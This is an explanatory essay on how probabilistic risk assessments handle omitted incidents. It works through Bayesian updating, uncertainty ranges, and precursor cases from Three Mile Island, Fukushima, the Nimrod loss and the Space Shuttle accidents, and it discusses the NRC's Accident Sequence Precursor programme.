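So far the example has taken the plant's own record at face value, without the usual Bayesian update of an industry-wide estimate, called the prior. For the rate of an event, the general formula for the updated estimate is

(a + k) / (b + T).

Here k is the number of events the plant recorded and T is the exposure, such as years of operation. The prior acts like an imaginary earlier record with a events in an exposure of b, so its estimate is a/b. The larger a and b are, the more real data is needed to change the result.

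Training slides published by the NRC apply this to the loss of outside power. The industry prior is worth 1.58 events in 43.96 years, or 0.036 a year, and the plant has recorded one event in 9.2 years. The updated estimate is

(1.58 + 1) / (43.96 + 9.2) ≈ 0.049 per year.

If an analyst missed the event but counted the 9.2 years, the estimate would be 0.030. Restoring the event raises the estimate by a factor of 2.58/1.58, or about 1.6. The exposure cancels out of this ratio, so the effect of one missing event depends only on how many events the analyst has already counted, including the imaginary ones in the prior. With a prior worth 20 events, one more event adds 5 percent.

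The formula strictly applies to events over time. *US Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2017) pairs it with a slightly different one for failures on demand, but the two give nearly the same answer when failures are rare. The formula can therefore estimate the effect of including the event that disabled both pumps. Suppose the analysts enter it in their data as one joint failure in 1,000 demands. Their prior for the common cause is 0.0001 per demand, the same as the original assumption.

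| What the prior is worth | Updated common-cause probability | Rise in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 events in 5,000 demands | 1.5 / 6,000 = 0.00025 | 2.4 times |
| 5 events in 50,000 demands | 6 / 51,000 ≈ 0.00012 | 1.2 times |

Both priors start from the same estimate, so readers cannot tell them apart from that estimate alone. With the stronger prior, the calculated accident frequency hardly changes, even though the incident appears in the data tables and the analysts have followed the correct procedure.

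This is not necessarily a mistake. If the prior summarises five real joint failures in 50,000 demands on very similar pumps, then 0.00012 is a better estimate than 0.001, and the tenfold rise gave too much weight to one chance failure. At the prior's rate, 1,000 demands would produce at least one joint failure about 10 percent of the time. But if the 50,000 demands came from pumps with a different design or water supply, the prior implies more certainty than the evidence supports. And if the industry's records also omit joint failures, the error affects every plant that starts from the same prior.

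St. Germain notes that the prior matters less as data accumulate. Single pumps start often enough to build up a record, so a bad prior is less of a concern for them. Joint failures matter most in the pump example, but they are so rare that a plant may never record enough of them to outweigh a bad prior.

### Why the uncertainty band does not cover the gap

A published core damage frequency may come with a range, but that range does not allow for everything the analysts missed. According to Siu and colleagues, the top of the range in past full-scope studies was typically at least ten times the bottom. Those ranges reflect uncertainty about the model's parameters. They usually leave out uncertainty about the model itself, and they leave out scenarios beyond the study's scope. Siu and colleagues give security threats and ageing as examples of such scenarios.

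The analysts of the invented plant could calculate such a range from their original data. Because the two pumps are alike, the analysts pool the records into 4 failures in 2,000 demands. An error in this shared estimate affects both pumps at once, and the NRC tells analysts to carry that correlation through the calculation where it is significant. If the analysts treat the 5 percent and the 0.1 demands a year as known, the 90 percent range for the accident frequency runs from about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The fully corrected frequencies all lie above this range, at 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ with the blocked intake, 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with the single failures and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ with the joint failure.

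The range measures how much a rate estimated from four failures could differ from the true rate by chance. It assumes that four is the correct count. If the analysts also treated the 5 percent as uncertain, the range would widen and might include the corrected pump figures. It would still not account for the blocked intake, because the model has no term for it.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose adding the missing term explicitly. They work on spaceflight, where early risk assessments of the Space Shuttle identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. In their method, every system in a fault tree can fail from the causes that the analysts modelled or from "unknown causes". If the two are independent, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

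P(unknown) = (P(total) − P(known)) / (1 − P(known)).

P(known) comes from the ordinary assessment, and P(total) from a judgment about how often systems of that kind fail for any reason. For example, the failure probabilities of launch vehicles have historically fallen no lower than about 1 in 200, so the authors think it reasonable to doubt that a new design will do better than 1 in 500. If a risk assessment of a new rocket gave 1 in 2,000, an engineer who believed the true figure was 1 in 500 would have to attribute three-quarters of the risk to unidentified causes. Under this method, a long run without failures also makes a large unknown cause less likely, whereas it has little or no effect on the results of a standard PRA.

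P(total) is hard to estimate for reactors. Rockets fail often enough to provide a track record, but the obvious source for reactors is the worldwide count of core damage accidents, and using it treats very different plants as interchangeable. Everett and Dezfuli also leave part of the mathematics unsolved, and their worked example assumes, for convenience, that the known and unknown risks rise and fall together. Even so, a rough allowance for unknown causes is probably closer to the truth than the zero that a standard PRA implies.

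By contrast, the NRC holds in its guidance that no analysis, probabilistic or otherwise, can deal with unknown failure modes, and it relies instead on layers of protection, safety margins and monitoring. When analysts know about a gap, they must either extend the model or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing part is insignificant. The blocked intake becomes a known gap once somebody finds the report of it. To keep its contribution below 10⁻⁶ per year, the analysts would have to show that fewer than 1 in 2,000 such blockages would damage the core. Their estimate is 1 in 100, so they would have to add the scenario to the model.

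## Have accidents followed incidents that the assessment left out?

The blocked intake is hypothetical, but several real accidents closely resembled incidents that were already on file. Sometimes the risk assessment contained no accident of that type, and sometimes the people in charge knew about the hazard in detail and carried on. Adding an incident to a model helps when analysts have overlooked something, but it helps much less when managers have already decided to accept the hazard.

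### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A pressurised-water reactor has a relief valve that opens when the pressure in the cooling circuit rises too far. It should then close again. If it sticks open, cooling water keeps escaping, and the crew has to notice the leak and replace the water before the core overheats.

In 1977, the relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant stuck open after a partial loss of feedwater, which lets the steam generators carry heat away from the reactor. The operators did not recognise what had happened, but the core survived. In March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island lost its feedwater completely. Its relief valve also stuck open, and the operators again failed to recognise it. Their later errors led to core damage. The NRC's *Retrospective PRA*, a lecture from a training course, presents the two events together as an example of early warning.

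The NRC had the Davis-Besse incident on record because the plant's owner had sent it a licensee event report. But the agency had no programme for analysing such reports as steps towards a core melt, although the Lewis group had asked for that kind of analysis in 1978. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, dates the start of the NRC's precursor programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The programme's first major report came out in June 1982.

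Analysts at about that time estimated the conditional core damage probability of the Davis-Besse incident at 0.07. The NRC now estimates it at about 0.001. The seventyfold difference shows how much the estimate depends on the model, but even the lower figure is high enough for the NRC to class the incident as a "significant precursor".

The lower figure fits less well with the core damage that followed at Three Mile Island. If each of the two incidents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, the probability that at least one would was about 0.2 percent. If each had a probability of 0.07, it was about 14 percent. The comparison is slightly biased against the newer models, because Three Mile Island lost all its feedwater and Davis-Besse lost only part. People also compare the two incidents only because one of them ended in core damage.

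Few plants had a PRA in 1979. WASH-1400 had included small leaks of coolant among its scenarios, so it already covered the kind of accident that a stuck-open valve causes. The Davis-Besse incident added evidence that a trained crew could misread such an accident.

An analysis in 1978 could plausibly have changed a decision, because the remedy was inexpensive. Crews at similar plants needed training and written procedures on how a stuck-open valve would look from the control room and what to do about it. Analysts could have recognized that need without a reliable probability, by asking whether another crew might make the same mistake.

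### Blayais and Fukushima Daiichi

On 27 December 1999 a storm cut the outside power to the Blayais plant in south-western France. The tide, a storm surge and wind-driven waves then sent water over the plant's dyke and into Units 1 and 2. The flood degraded the system that supplies cooling water to Unit 1's safety equipment. In both units it disabled the pumps that spray water inside the containment building and the low-pressure pumps that would refill the reactor after a large leak. Staff lost road access to the site.

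Siu, Gifford and colleagues at the NRC (2018), in *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events*, put the conditional core damage probability of the Blayais flood above 1 in 1,000. They write that the flood apparently had little impact on the wider PRA community until after Fukushima. Yet it had been publicized before then. Their references include a French institute's 2001 report, papers at a European conference in 2000 and an international workshop on flooding in 2005, and a talk on the lessons of Blayais at the NRC's own annual conference in March 2010.

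A year after that talk, an earthquake cut the outside power to Fukushima Daiichi and a tsunami flooded its emergency power supplies. Three reactor cores melted. The plant's PRAs had left out tsunamis and assumed that a neighbouring reactor could supply power, although a single natural event at Blayais had already cut outside power and flooded safety equipment at two reactors.

It is much less certain that Blayais would have changed a decision in Japan than it is in the case of Davis-Besse. A storm on a French estuary doesn't show how often a large tsunami reaches the Japanese coast, and a PRA of the tsunami would have needed that frequency. But analysts can also assume that water has reached the diesel generators, whatever the cause, and work out what happens next. Watertight doors and a power supply on higher ground are sensible precautions even if nobody can agree on the frequency. The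 plant's owner would still have had to pay for them on the basis of a foreign incident, while its own PRAs estimated that the risk was very low.

Siu and colleagues reviewed ten storm and flood incidents and found that those at Hinkley Point in England in 1981 and Turkey Point in Florida in 1992 were similar to the one at Blayais. They suggest that analysts could reasonably count both as precursors to Fukushima. Several of the team had known little or nothing about the Hinkley Point flood before the review.

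### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the public inquiry, explained that the fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The inquiry published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the executive summary, lists three design changes that together created the hazard. The manufacturer fitted a duct for hot engine air in about 1969. Its successor company added a cooling unit in about 1979, which extended the hot ductwork, and added air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

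Both elements of the accident, leaking fuel and a hot-air duct, had appeared separately in earlier incidents. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing much alarm. Then, on 22 November 2004, ground crew checking another Nimrod, XV227, after a flight found that a section of the hot-air duct had burst. According to the defence ministry's account to Parliament, reproduced in Da4orce's aviation forum post *Nimrod Information*, a unit inquiry blamed corrosion and recommended new ducts across the fleet as soon as possible. That dealt with the failed part, but according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, nobody considered what the burst duct implied for the rest of the fleet or for its safety case, and the ministry tended to treat incidents as one-offs. Nor did anyone monitor the trend in fuel leaks or analyse earlier duct failures.

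The ministry's project team and its contractors drew up that safety case between 2001 and 2005, so the duct burst before they had finished. Their list of hazards included a possible fire there, as H73, but BAE Systems, the main contractor, left the entry open and unclassified, meaning it had neither settled the question nor rated the risk. The review found that people took 30 years of flying as reassurance that the Nimrod was safe.

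Baber, the leader of the project team, gave the inquest a slightly different account. He said the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action, Army Technology reported. Both accounts can be true if somebody graded the hazard after BAE had left it blank. Either way, the safety case included the accident that later happened but gave no sound reason for thinking it unlikely.

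A proper look at the leaks and the burst duct might have saved the aircraft. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the finding that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, though a leaking coupling remained a realistic possibility. Studying old coupling leaks might therefore have led engineers to the wrong source of fuel. But the hot duct was the ignition source in either case, and the RAF could have dealt with it without knowing where the fuel would come from. The burst duct of 2004 was therefore the more useful warning, and it is fairly plausible that examining it would have changed the decision.

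### O-rings and foam on the Space Shuttle

NASA lost two Space Shuttles to hazards that its engineers had seen many times. Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas burned through a solid rocket booster joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights. In one case the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius, which managers took to mean a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. The erosion was evidence that the joint did not work as intended, and nobody could predict how deep it would go next time.

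During that investigation, the Shuttle's programme manager cited the handling of another problem, foam damage to the orbiter, to show how well the programme managed risk. Insulating foam had been breaking off the External Tank, which carries the fuel for the main engines. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) quoted his testimony 17 years later, in its report on how foam had destroyed a second Shuttle. In January 2003 a piece had come off the left bipod ramp, a block of foam where the tank attaches to the orbiter, and breached the leading edge of Columbia's left wing. The orbiter and its crew of seven were lost on 1 February.

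The original design requirements did not permit the tank to shed debris. They required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table. Yet debris damaged the orbiter on every flight, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 pits in their tiles. With each safe landing, NASA's staff saw foam damage less as a danger to the crew and more as something to repair between flights.

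Debris from a booster did much worse damage in December 1988, when it hit Atlantis, left 707 marks and knocked off a whole tile. The missing tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. The mission's commander told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through.

In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, Atlantis lost a piece of the left bipod ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required engineers to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers instead assigned an "action" to the tank's project office and let the deadline slip until after two more flights.

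At the review that cleared the first of those flights, NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent probability that the ramp area would not shed foam. The office counted only the 61 flights since the previous loss that NASA knew of, and it treated the left and right ramps alike, although no picture had shown the right one losing foam. With two ramps per flight, that made one loss from 122 ramps, or 0.8 percent, which is probably where the 99 percent came from. The Board called the calculation a "sleight-of-hand effort" and made its own count.

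| Losses counted | Opportunities for a loss | Chance per opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| The latest one | 61 flights, two ramps each | 0.8% |
| The four that NASA had noticed by October 2002 | 71 flights with usable pictures of the left ramp | 5.6% |
| All seven, including Columbia's last flight | 72 flights with usable pictures of the left ramp | 9.7% |

The middle row uses only what NASA could have counted at the time, and its figure is already seven times the safety office's. NASA's pictures also showed two more losses, in 1992 and 1994, but nobody noticed them until the Board ordered a search.

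Even a correct rate would have shown only how often foam came off. Managers also took reassurance from 112 flights without serious foam damage. For the bipod ramp, only the four flights on which they knew it had shed foam were relevant. If each such loss had a one-in-four chance of destroying the orbiter, four harmless losses in a row would still happen nearly a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Four harmless losses are therefore weak evidence that the orbiter could tolerate them, and counting all 112 flights makes that evidence look much stronger than it is.

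The Board thought a more serious classification in October 2002 might have kept Columbia on the ground or changed how managers responded to the foam strike. It also described a rescue or repair that might have brought the crew home if NASA had discovered the damage while Columbia was in orbit. But managers were under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station on time, so they would have had to weigh a better risk estimate against the schedule.

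### Overlooked or tolerated?

Of these cases, only Fukushima clearly involved a type of accident that the model left out. At Three Mile Island, the regulator had the report of the earlier incident but had not analysed it. The Nimrod's safety case included the hazard, and the Shuttle programme had accepted the risk from debris in 1992, in Integrated Hazard Report 37.

In the Nimrod and Shuttle cases, the hazard was on file but lacked a classification that could have triggered further work. NASA did not call the October 2002 foam loss an anomaly, and BAE did not rate hazard H73. These omissions had much the same effect as losing the record of the incident.

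NASA's procedures made such omissions easier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to revisit a hazard analysis when somebody changed the design or replaced a component, but not when something went wrong in flight. Engineers therefore did not update Hazard Report 37 after the foam loss in October 2002. An update would have forced them to consider why the foam came off and what it could do to the heat shield. *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a later chapter of the board's report, adds that safety staff often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for it.

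A full PRA would not necessarily have stopped either flight. NASA's managers had an estimate of the probability of failure, but it was too low, which suited the schedule. Including the omitted losses would have corrected the estimate, but somebody would also have needed the authority, or a rule, to delay a launch because of it. At Fukushima, by contrast, adding the flood scenario was a necessary first step, because the owner could not weigh a risk that its PRAs left out.

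### The problem of hindsight

These cases are famous because accidents followed. After an accident, investigators can usually find an earlier incident that resembles it, but most incidents are not followed by an accident. According to Sattison, reviewers for the NRC's first precursor report examined about 19,400 licensee event reports and identified 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979, or about one per 115 reports and 15 a year. US commercial power reactors had one core damage accident in that period. An account of the one precursor that matched it cannot show how often omissions matter, because it leaves out the other precursors and the accidents that had no precursor.

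Ranking the precursors helps, but it would not have led straight to the relief valve. The NRC lecture lists the 14 worst US precursors, those with a conditional core damage probability of at least 0.01. Eleven of them happened before the Three Mile Island accident, and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse is not among them. At 0.07 it would have ranked third, behind the Browns Ferry fire and an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant, but its current value of 0.001 is well below the cutoff. Six of the eleven involved feedwater failures, so a regulator working down the list would have started with feedwater systems. That might have helped, since the Three Mile Island accident began with a loss of feedwater, but it would not have taught crews to recognise an open valve.

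Hindsight can also create patterns. Five of the seven known losses of bipod foam were on flights by Columbia, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board at first considered criticising NASA for missing the trend. It then noticed that Columbia had carried a suitable camera for longer than most of the other orbiters. Usable pictures of the ramp existed for 26 of its 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30. The Board concluded that the pattern probably came from the cameras. (They may not explain all of it. On flights with usable pictures, Columbia lost foam 5 times in 26 and the other orbiters twice in 47.)

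Some people asked for action before the accidents, so at least some of the warnings could be recognised without hindsight. The Lewis group wanted precursors analysed six months before Three Mile Island. The RAF's unit inquiry recommended replacing the hot-air ducts nearly two years before the fire, and NASA's photo analysts wanted the October 2002 loss treated as an anomaly. However, these cases don't show how often similar requests concern hazards that never cause an accident, and an organisation that acted on every request might waste money.

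To measure how often omissions matter, researchers would have to take every incident from some period, record which ones the risk assessment covered before anyone knew what followed, and then compare the accidents that followed covered and omitted incidents. The NRC's precursor programme comes closest, because its analysts score each year's incidents whether or not an accident follows. But they have repeatedly changed both the selection criteria and the models, so Sattison warns against using the programme's reports to determine overall trends in risk. The programme also does not record whether the plant's own PRA had included each accident sequence, which the comparison requires.

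## How can a single incident show what a model lacks?

Analysts can test a risk model on a single incident without waiting for an accident. They enter the incident into the model and calculate its conditional core damage probability, which shows how close the plant came to core damage if the model is right. The changes they must first make so the model can represent the incident are often more useful, because each one shows something the model lacked.

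The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme does this for US reactors. Its report on 1980 and 1981, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984), lists among the programme's objectives a search for accident sequences that were "not predicted or poorly predicted" in the PRAs of the time.

### From a report to a probability

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), Idaho National Laboratory first screens the licensee event reports and drops about 85 percent of them. It keeps a report if it describes a reactor trip with complications, an event that could start an accident (such as a loss of outside power), or the failure of an important safety system. Reviewers also keep any report of something that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. An NRC analyst then reviews the remaining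 reports and eliminates more, often with a simple pessimistic calculation.

The analyst maps each remaining incident onto the NRC's own model of the plant, which is separate from the owner's PRA. Equipment that failed in the incident gets a failure probability of 1, while equipment that worked keeps its usual failure probability because it might not have worked. If the model cannot represent what happened, the analyst changes the model. The analyst then recalculates, first without any repairs by the crew and then with the repairs or substitutes the crew could have managed. A second analyst checks the work, and the owner gets 30 days to comment on any incident that counts as a precursor.

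If the reactor tripped, the result is a conditional core damage probability. If equipment was broken but nothing happened that required it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An incident is a precursor if either figure reaches 1 in a million and a "significant precursor" if it reaches 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. (For trips the lower threshold can be higher than 1 in a million, so that routine trips in which all the safety equipment worked do not count.)

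The hypothetical plant with two diesel generators can illustrate the second kind of calculation. It loses outside power 0.05 times a year, and if neither diesel runs, the crew fails to restore power in time on one occasion in ten. Suppose that diesel A fails its monthly test and turns out to have been broken for 30 days, for a reason that could not affect diesel B. During those days the probability of having no diesel power was 0.021 instead of 0.0014, so the fault raised the probability of core damage by

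0.05 × (30/365) × (0.021 − 0.0014) × 0.1 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁶.

That makes it a precursor. If staff had also taken diesel B out of service for maintenance on 5 of the 30 days, the plant would have had no diesels on those days, and the increase would have been about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, more than nine times as much.

An analyst can miss an overlap like this. Owners do not usually file a licensee event report when only one of several redundant trains of equipment fails, and analysts do not search the plant's other reports more than a year from the event. They also do not redo a finished analysis when a later report reveals a second fault, although they check for the overlap if the later report itself looks like a precursor. Analysts find some of the overlaps they would otherwise miss through inspection reports and conversations with the NRC's regional staff.

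### The first study and the Browns Ferry fire

The 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 come from the programme's first study, published in 1982 as NUREG/CR-2497. Reviewers had picked 529 of the roughly 19,400 reports for detailed examination, and they judged 52 of the precursors significant. (The present threshold of 1 in 1,000 came later.)

The study drew so much criticism that Science Applications, the contractor that had done much of the work, set up a separate team of its staff to review it. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) defended the screening as a reasonable way to reduce a huge set of reports to a manageable one, but accepted that it was subjective. Reviewers at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, had applied their own criteria to the 52 significant events and rejected 14. They thought 8 of the 52 did not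 meet even the study's criteria.

The models were crude. According to Sattison, the analysts had one set of event trees for pressurised-water reactors and another for boiling-water reactors, each covering only four initiating events: loss of feedwater, loss of outside power, a leak of coolant and a broken steam line. They had to draw new trees for some incidents that fitted none of the four.

One analysis treated the Browns Ferry fire of March 1975 as a loss of feedwater. An engineer had been using a candle to check for air leaks around cables, and the cables caught fire. The crew shut Unit 1 down at 12:51 pm, about half an hour after the fire began. Within ten minutes the fire had cut power to cooling systems, and the valves on the main steam lines had closed, which stopped the steam-driven feedwater pumps. The reactor was still producing heat at high pressure, and the systems designed to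 inject water at that pressure were not working.

At 1:20 pm the crew opened relief valves by remote control to lower the pressure enough for ordinary low-pressure pumps to refill the reactor. This worked until about 6 pm, when the valves failed closed and the pressure rose again. The crew regained control of the valves nearly four hours later. The water level never fell below 1.22 metres above the fuel.

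The analysts used an event tree to work through whether the reactor shut down, whether high-pressure injection worked and, if not, whether the crew could lower the pressure, inject water with low-pressure pumps and keep the core cool in the long run. They set the failure probability of high-pressure injection to 1 and calculated a conditional core damage probability of 0.4. The NRC's current list has the same figure.

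INPO objected to the second answer. One pump in the system that moves the control rods had kept running and was supplying about 100 gallons a minute at high pressure. Basin and colleagues cite a calculation that about 218 gallons a minute, starting 40 minutes after shutdown, would have kept the core covered. The crew could have raised the pump's output to about 225 gallons a minute by opening a single valve. The crew could also have connected the equivalent pumps of Unit 2.

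The dispute comes down to the probability, q, that the crew would have failed to get enough water in at high pressure. If everything else in the tree stays the same, the paths on which high-pressure injection fails contribute

q × 0.4.

The study set q, the probability that the crew would fail to open the valve, at 1. If the crew would have opened it nine times out of ten, q is 0.1 and these paths contribute 0.04. The industry's estimate for the whole incident was below 0.004, so if INPO changed nothing else, q must have been under 1 percent. That seems too confident for a crew dealing with a cable fire and unreliable instruments, especially as nobody used the valve that day. But the crew had less reason to try it while the low-pressure pumps were working, so 1 was too pessimistic.

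Basin and colleagues drew an even more detailed tree of the options for high-pressure injection, which would have given a third answer. The first study's model made the incident look worse because it had no branch for the control-rod pumps, which were a way to save the reactor. Reviewers who use an incident to find gaps in a model can overlook this kind of omission if they search only for missing ways to damage the reactor.

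### Why were the industry's estimates so much lower?

In a 2017 blog post, Lochbaum compared the industry's estimates with the NRC's. The industry's estimates averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's for the ten highest-ranked events in the first study. They averaged 12.7 percent for ten violations that the NRC had rated yellow or red since 2000, meaning that each raised the probability of core damage by at least 1 in 100,000. He concluded that the gap had narrowed "only a smidgen" despite decades of better models and data.

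The first average includes the Three Mile Island accident, for which both sides gave a probability of 100 percent because the core really was damaged. Without it, the other nine average

(10 × 11.8 − 100) / 9 = 2.0 percent.

On that basis the industry's share rose from 2 percent to 12.7 percent, narrowing the gap by a factor of about six. The closest match was below 7 percent among the nine early events and 50 percent among the later ten. The 50 percent match was for a 2005 violation at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where workers had routinely drained the suction pipes of emergency cooling pumps.

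The two groups are not equivalent, though, because the first consists of incidents and the second of violations, and Lochbaum gives no rule for choosing these ten from all the yellow and red findings. Both groups also include only cases that the NRC had rated as serious, so the NRC's estimates would tend to be higher even if the two sides' errors were equally large and purely random. For example, a violation that an owner rated yellow and the NRC rated green could not appear in the comparison. This effect probably does not explain a fiftyfold gap, but it could explain part of an eightfold one.

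The industry's main complaint about the early figures concerned the standard event trees. Cottrell and colleagues report that owners argued the trees overlooked features of particular plants that would have made some events less serious, as at Browns Ferry. INPO also used information beyond the licensee event reports, which it claimed was necessary to judge how serious an event was. For their second report, the programme's analysts sent draft descriptions of the incidents to the affected owners. More than 80 percent replied, and the analysts added some events and removed others as a result. For the violations after 2000, Lochbaum gives the owners' figures but not their reasons. Owners have an interest in a low figure because it determines the colour of the finding.

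The outcomes of the early incidents could not show whose estimates were right. The first study put the probability of core damage at 0.4 for the Browns Ferry fire and 0.25 for an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California. If both figures were correct, the chance that neither incident would damage a core was 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent. The industry's much lower figures made that outcome nearly certain. Neither core was damaged, which favours the industry's figures by a factor of about two, far too little to decide between estimates that differed by factors of a hundred.

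Lochbaum compared the two sides' models to a speedometer that shows a tenth of the true speed, and wanted the NRC either to close the gap or to abandon the method. Unlike the speedometer's constant error, the ratios vary widely, from under 1 percent for the fire to 50 percent at Palo Verde, so the two sides would also disagree about which incidents deserve attention first. A large disagreement is still useful to an analyst looking for omissions, because it points to incidents where one model contains something the other lacks.

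The study also added up the probabilities to estimate how often severe core damage had occurred across the industry, and got a range of 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. Much of the controversy was about this figure. Three Mile Island accounts for a large part of it, since one accident in the study's 432 reactor-years is 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. Scoring the Browns Ferry fire at 0.004 instead of 0.4 would have lowered the top of the range by only about a fifth. Basin and colleagues regarded the figure as a rough indicator of past performance and advised against comparing it with the core melt frequency of a particular plant.

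### What does the programme find now?

The NRC still runs the programme and keeps a public database of every precursor since it began. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 licensee event reports issued in 2024, of which 24 remained after screening for analysis as potential precursors. Both numbers were higher than the year before but still close to historical lows. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) was published in June 2026.

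The most recent significant precursor dates from 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse found cracked nozzles and damage to the reactor vessel head, along with faults in the emergency cooling equipment. The NRC estimated that these problems increased the probability of core damage by 0.006. The NRC listed no event at a commercial nuclear power plant in a report to Congress, written after July 2025, on "abnormal occurrences", which include significant precursors.

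Smaller precursors continue to appear. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) counts 149 from 2008 to 2017, including 13 in 2017. Fifty began with an initiating event, and the other 99 were faults found before any event required the equipment. About a quarter of those 99 faults had existed for at least ten years. Analysts who assumed that routine tests would reveal such faults within weeks underestimated how long the equipment would be unavailable.

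The same report concludes that the decade's precursors revealed no new component failure modes and that the likelihood and effects of accident sequences had not changed. This is reassuring about the parts of the plant that the NRC models in detail. It is weaker evidence that the models omit nothing, because most of the screening criteria name events and systems that analysts already consider important. An unfamiliar kind of incident passes the screening only if reviewers judge that it should.

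For years, analysts assigned no probability to many potentially important incidents that had passed the screening. The annual reports that Sattison summarises list these incidents as "impractical" to analyse, in some cases because the analysts had too little information.

| Years | Precursors | Potentially significant but not analysed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1989 | 62 | 55 |
| 1990–1992 | 84 | 149 |
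| 1993–1994 | 25 | 31 |
| 1995–1997 | 29 | 3 |

Over the ten years, the second group had 238 incidents and the first had 200. Nobody knows how many of the 238 would have reached the threshold. Far fewer incidents fell into the second group after the programme adopted plant-specific models with more initiating events in its 1994 analyses, which suggests that the earlier models could not represent some of the incidents. If so, a reader looking for gaps in those models would have learned more from the list of rejected incidents than from the ranking of precursors.

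Most of the NRC's plant models still do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, even though the highest-scoring precursor on the NRC's list is a fire. If a fire trips a reactor, analysts still assess what happened. But if a pump is found broken, the calculation leaves out the fires in which the plant would have needed that pump. The analyst has to look through the owner's fire studies, some from the mid-1990s, and judge whether they would change the result.

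### A worse storm

In a precursor calculation, analysts consider what would have happened if more equipment had failed but, as Siu and colleagues point out, not what would have happened if the storm or flood had been worse. In December 1982 the rivers beside the Dresden plant in Illinois rose two feet above their historical maximum. The service water pumps, which supply the plant with cooling water, survived, but a higher flood could have disabled them. To score such an incident, the analyst keeps the actual water level and adds random failures. Even if the water stops an inch below the pumps, they are assigned the same failure probability as on a dry day.

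Hurricane Andrew passed directly over the Turkey Point plant in Florida in August 1992. Siu and colleagues reviewed ten incidents, six of them in the US, and Andrew had the highest conditional core damage probability of those six. At 2 × 10⁻⁴, it was still below the threshold for a significant precursor. The wind damaged a neighbouring oil- or gas-fired unit's chimney, which might have hit the building that housed Unit 4's diesel generators if it had fallen. Staff kept cooling water flowing by clearing debris from the strainers every hour.

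Starting the shutdown early also helped. The plant's commitments to the NRC required it to start shutting down only two hours before it expected hurricane-force winds. Turkey Point had revised its emergency procedure, largely because the plant manager had worked at another Florida plant during a hurricane in 1979. Its staff estimated that they needed eight hours and started the evening before. The storm came two hours earlier than they had first expected, and Unit 4 reached hot shutdown 35 minutes before the eye arrived. A calculation that begins with two reactors already shut down leaves out the chance that another manager would have kept to the two-hour rule.

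Analysts could include a worse storm by calculating the damage at a range of water levels or wind speeds. They would then need to know how often storms reach each level, which they cannot learn from a single incident. The NRC's approach avoids that problem and keeps the scores of different incidents reasonably comparable. But anyone who uses the scores to choose incidents to study will overlook the flood that stopped just short of the pumps, so Siu and colleagues warn against relying on the scores alone.

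A path missing from the model also adds nothing to the score. If an analyst notices the path and adds it, the incident has led to a correction of the model. Otherwise the low score can look like evidence that the incident was harmless.

### Reading an incident without scoring it

Analysts can instead ask how a current PRA would treat each step of an incident. This doesn't require a probability, so an incident can be useful even if the reactor never tripped.

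The NRC commissioned a review of this kind in the late 1990s. Three experts studied 30 fires at nuclear plants and published the results as NUREG/CR-6738. Siu and colleagues report that the experts analyzed each fire twice. They first followed the events in order and asked how a fire PRA of the time would handle them. Then they went through the parts of a fire PRA, such as ignition, detection, suppression and the plant's response, and asked what the fire showed about each. The fires provided real examples of problems analysts already knew about, including equipment that starts by itself when its cables burn and crews who have to leave the control room. They also included events that the methods of the time might not handle well, such as several fires in one incident and repairs for which no procedure existed.

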